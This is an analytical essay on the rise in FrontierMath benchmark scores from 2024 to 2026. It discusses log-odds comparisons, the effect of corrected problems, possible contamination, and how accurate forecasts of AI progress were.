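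### The scores and the tests behind them

The September score for Tiers 1 to 3 comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Date | Top score | Problems | Tester and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% | early version of Tiers 1 to 3 | Epoch AI, using the original paper's test code |
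| End of 2025 | 40.7% | original Tiers 1 to 3 | Epoch AI, up to 1 million tokens, with Python |
| April 2026 | 52.4% (GPT-5.5 Pro) | original Tiers 1 to 3 | OpenAI, very high effort in a research environment |
| June 2026 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | corrected Tiers 1 to 3 | Epoch AI, up to 1 million tokens, with Python |
| June 2026 | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | corrected Tier 4 | Epoch AI, up to 1 million tokens, with Python |
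| September 2026 | 94% | Tiers 1 to 3, almost certainly corrected | reported by Todd, settings not stated |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | corrected Tier 4 | OpenAI, best result at any effort level |

The 40.7% is 118 of the 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1 to 3. The table leaves out OpenAI's December 2024 score of about 25% for o3 because Epoch AI got a much lower score when it tested the released model.

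The early version was also easier than the completed one. Tier 3 made up a quarter of the problems in late November 2024 and two fifths by February 2025, so the 2025 models faced a harder mix than the models at launch.

Tier 4 came out in July 2025, when its top score was about 5%. That autumn, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, still on the original problems.

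### From points to log-odds

The logistic curve suggests a fairer way to compare gains at different points on the scale, which is to convert each score p to its log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 2% becomes −3.9, 40.7% becomes −0.4, 87% becomes 1.9 and 94% becomes 2.8.

| Period (Tiers 1 to 3) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to end of 2025 | 38.7 | 3.5 |
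| End of 2025 to June 2026 | 46.3 | 2.3 |
| June to September 2026 | 7 | 0.9 |

If all the problems were equally hard, the jump from 40.7% to 87% would be a smaller gain in ability than the earlier jump, even though it was larger in percentage points. But it took only five and a half months, compared with nearly 14 for the earlier jump, so progress in log-odds seems to have sped up from about 0.25 to 0.42 units a month.

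The change of test version undermines that comparison. The audit found that between a third and 43% of the original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 may have been impossible to answer correctly. If so, the best model at the end of 2025 was already solving 61% to 71% of the sound problems. Measured on those problems alone, the earlier gain is about 4 units and the later one 1.0 to 1.5, assuming the launch version had the same share of errors. That is about 0.3 units a month for the earlier period and 0.2 to 0.3 for the later one, so the apparent speed-up disappears.

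The problems also vary in difficulty. On the questions of widely varying difficulty used earlier to illustrate the logistic curve, a rise from 2% to 40.7% takes 6.2 units of ability, and a rise from 40.7% to 87% takes nearly the same, 5.8. FrontierMath's spread of difficulty is hard to establish because the tier labels don't match how hard the problems are for models. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 problems and 32% of all problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a mathematician, suggests that many supposedly research-level problems needed few new ideas.

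Small differences in score near 0% or 100% also change the log-odds a lot. The launch score was "under 2%", and if it was 1%, the first gain is 4.2 units instead of 3.5. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 means it solved 40 of 41 problems. If it had missed one more, its log-odds would have been 0.7 lower.

### What explains the rise

Correcting faulty problems explains most of the 46-point jump in the first half of 2026. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, the top score on the original Tiers 1 to 3 rose by 12 points to 52.4%, set by GPT-5.5 Pro. The same model then scored 87.7% on the corrected version, about the same as Claude Fable 5. So about 35 of the 46 points appeared without any change in the leading model, though a few of those may come from differences in settings.

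Better elicitation seems to have contributed much less to Epoch AI's own results. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold for all models and reran several recent, high-performing ones. GPT-5 had gained only 4 points from the same change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before the benchmark, scored 1% when Epoch AI tested it on the completed version. Adjusting the scaffold could not have raised the models of 2024 to 40%. But developers had trained the leading models of 2025 to reason at length, and rerunning old models can't show how much of the benefit of that training came from new ability and how much from letting models compute for longer.

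Some of the later rise came from models more reliably solving problems that had already been solved at least once. In October 2025, the best single run had solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3, but Epoch AI counted 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, that models had solved at least once. Models from two or more groups of runs had solved 140 of them. Epoch AI proposed checking whether future gains came from these 165 problems or from ones no model had solved.

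The audit suggests that the 57% understates the share of sound problems models had solved. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, roughly 193 were sound, and the number models had solved at least once was equal to 85% of that number. If all the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed had been impossible, models had solved nearly all the sound ones. By late 2025, models could therefore occasionally solve most of the sound problems in the lower tiers, and much of the remaining gain was in solving them more consistently.

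Tier 4 provides better evidence that models learned to solve new problems. At launch, models had solved only 3 of its problems, and had relied on assumptions they didn't fully justify. They had solved 9 by autumn 2025 and 20 when GPT-5.4 came out. By late September 2026, models had solved every problem in the corrected set at least once, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to the intended one.

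Contamination can't explain most of the rise. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access to the problems, yet Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected test in June. Results on the problems withheld from OpenAI support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems where OpenAI had the solutions, but even if access caused that whole gap, it added only about 8 points to the model's total. With only 53 withheld solutions, the true gap could be zero or as large as 25 points.

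We don't know how much of the rise came from training on similar problems, because outsiders can't train the leading companies' older models on the same problems as their newer ones. OpenAI could have learned a lot from FrontierMath without training on any of the benchmark's problems, for example by using scores to decide which areas of mathematics to train its models on.

GPT-6 Astra's other results are consistent with a focus on mathematics. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of six problems. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both models 61 on its broad Intelligence Index and puts GPT-6 Astra only two points ahead on its coding index. Lee lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the ECI, with GPT-6 Astra stronger in mathematics than in software. A new model can therefore make a large gain on FrontierMath without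 improving nearly as much in other areas.

General ability clearly rose too over the full two years. The ECI, which includes FrontierMath as one of many tests, increased by more than 30 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5. Models also did much better on the newly written problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and GPT-6 Astra has solved Erdős problems that were open when its training ended. These last two results are both in mathematics, so they are stronger evidence of real mathematical ability than of general ability.

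### How well people predicted the scores

Forecasters predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath results remarkably well. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey with the results. The last column below shows the size of each error in log-odds. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, is scored on a scale where 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is a human expert's, rather than as a percentage.

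| Benchmark | Original reference score | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 too high |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

The forecasts missed by nearly 13 points on OSWorld and 7 on SWE-bench Verified, but the two errors are about equal in log-odds. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were probably more inclined than most people to predict fast progress. They also had some help on FrontierMath, because the organizers raised its reference score to 24% after o3's announcement.

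That announcement may have led others to expect too much. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7% when 15 people had taken part. A Metaculus estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, much closer to the result.

Longer-range forecasts were far too low. Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and predicted a top score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The panel's question appears to have concerned Tiers 1 to 3, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines saturation as a score of at least 90% on those tiers. Only the original version existed at the time, and the top score on it passed 32% in 2025, a year before the deadline. The later correction therefore doesn't explain why the forecast was too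 low.

GPT-5, released in the month Todd joined the panel, scored 25% in Epoch AI's first test. The rise from there to 32% is about 0.3 units of log-odds, less than two months' progress at the average pace up to the end of 2025. Todd gives two reasons for the mistake. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the faster and slower trends. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. This is nearly true near the bottom of the scale, where the rises are 0.7 and 0.8 units of log-odds, but it can't hold near the top, because a score of 60% can't double.

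Todd was still more optimistic than most. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the panel expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public 50%, and that 23% of the experts expected saturation by then. The top score reached 94% in September 2026. But the forecasters were predicting scores on the original version, which nobody knew had errors. Those errors probably capped scores between 57% and 67%, so no model could have reached 75% without guessing the faulty answers in the key.

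The same problem affected Tier 4. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the top score would reach 90% by the end of the year. Under the market's rules, a corrected version of comparable difficulty would count. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% the next month, after Epoch AI had corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. It is impossible to tell how far the traders had underestimated the models and how far they had overestimated the test.

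As with FrontierMath, the panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that the top score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

### Why straight lines fail

People often forecast a benchmark by drawing a straight line through its recent scores. Suppose that a model family gains exactly one unit of log-odds every quarter, starting from 1.8%. Its scores in successive quarters are:

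1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1%, 95.3%

A straight line through 1.8% and 4.7% predicts about 14% for the fifth quarter, when the score is 50%. A line through 50.0% and 73.1% predicts an impossible 119% for the eighth quarter. The forecaster expects too little near the bottom of the scale and too much near the top, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

Drawing the line in log-odds fixes this but doesn't account for errors in the test. A line through FrontierMath's scores at launch and at the end of 2025 predicts about 51% for late April 2026 in points and about 64% in log-odds. The top score on the original version was 52.4%, so the line in points came closer. For June, the same lines predict about 56% and 73%, but the score on the corrected version was 87%. Epoch AI had projected 70% for the first half of 2026, which was too high for the original version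 and too low for the corrected one. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the test's ceiling as well as the models' progress. Before the audit, the best public estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were 10% or less.
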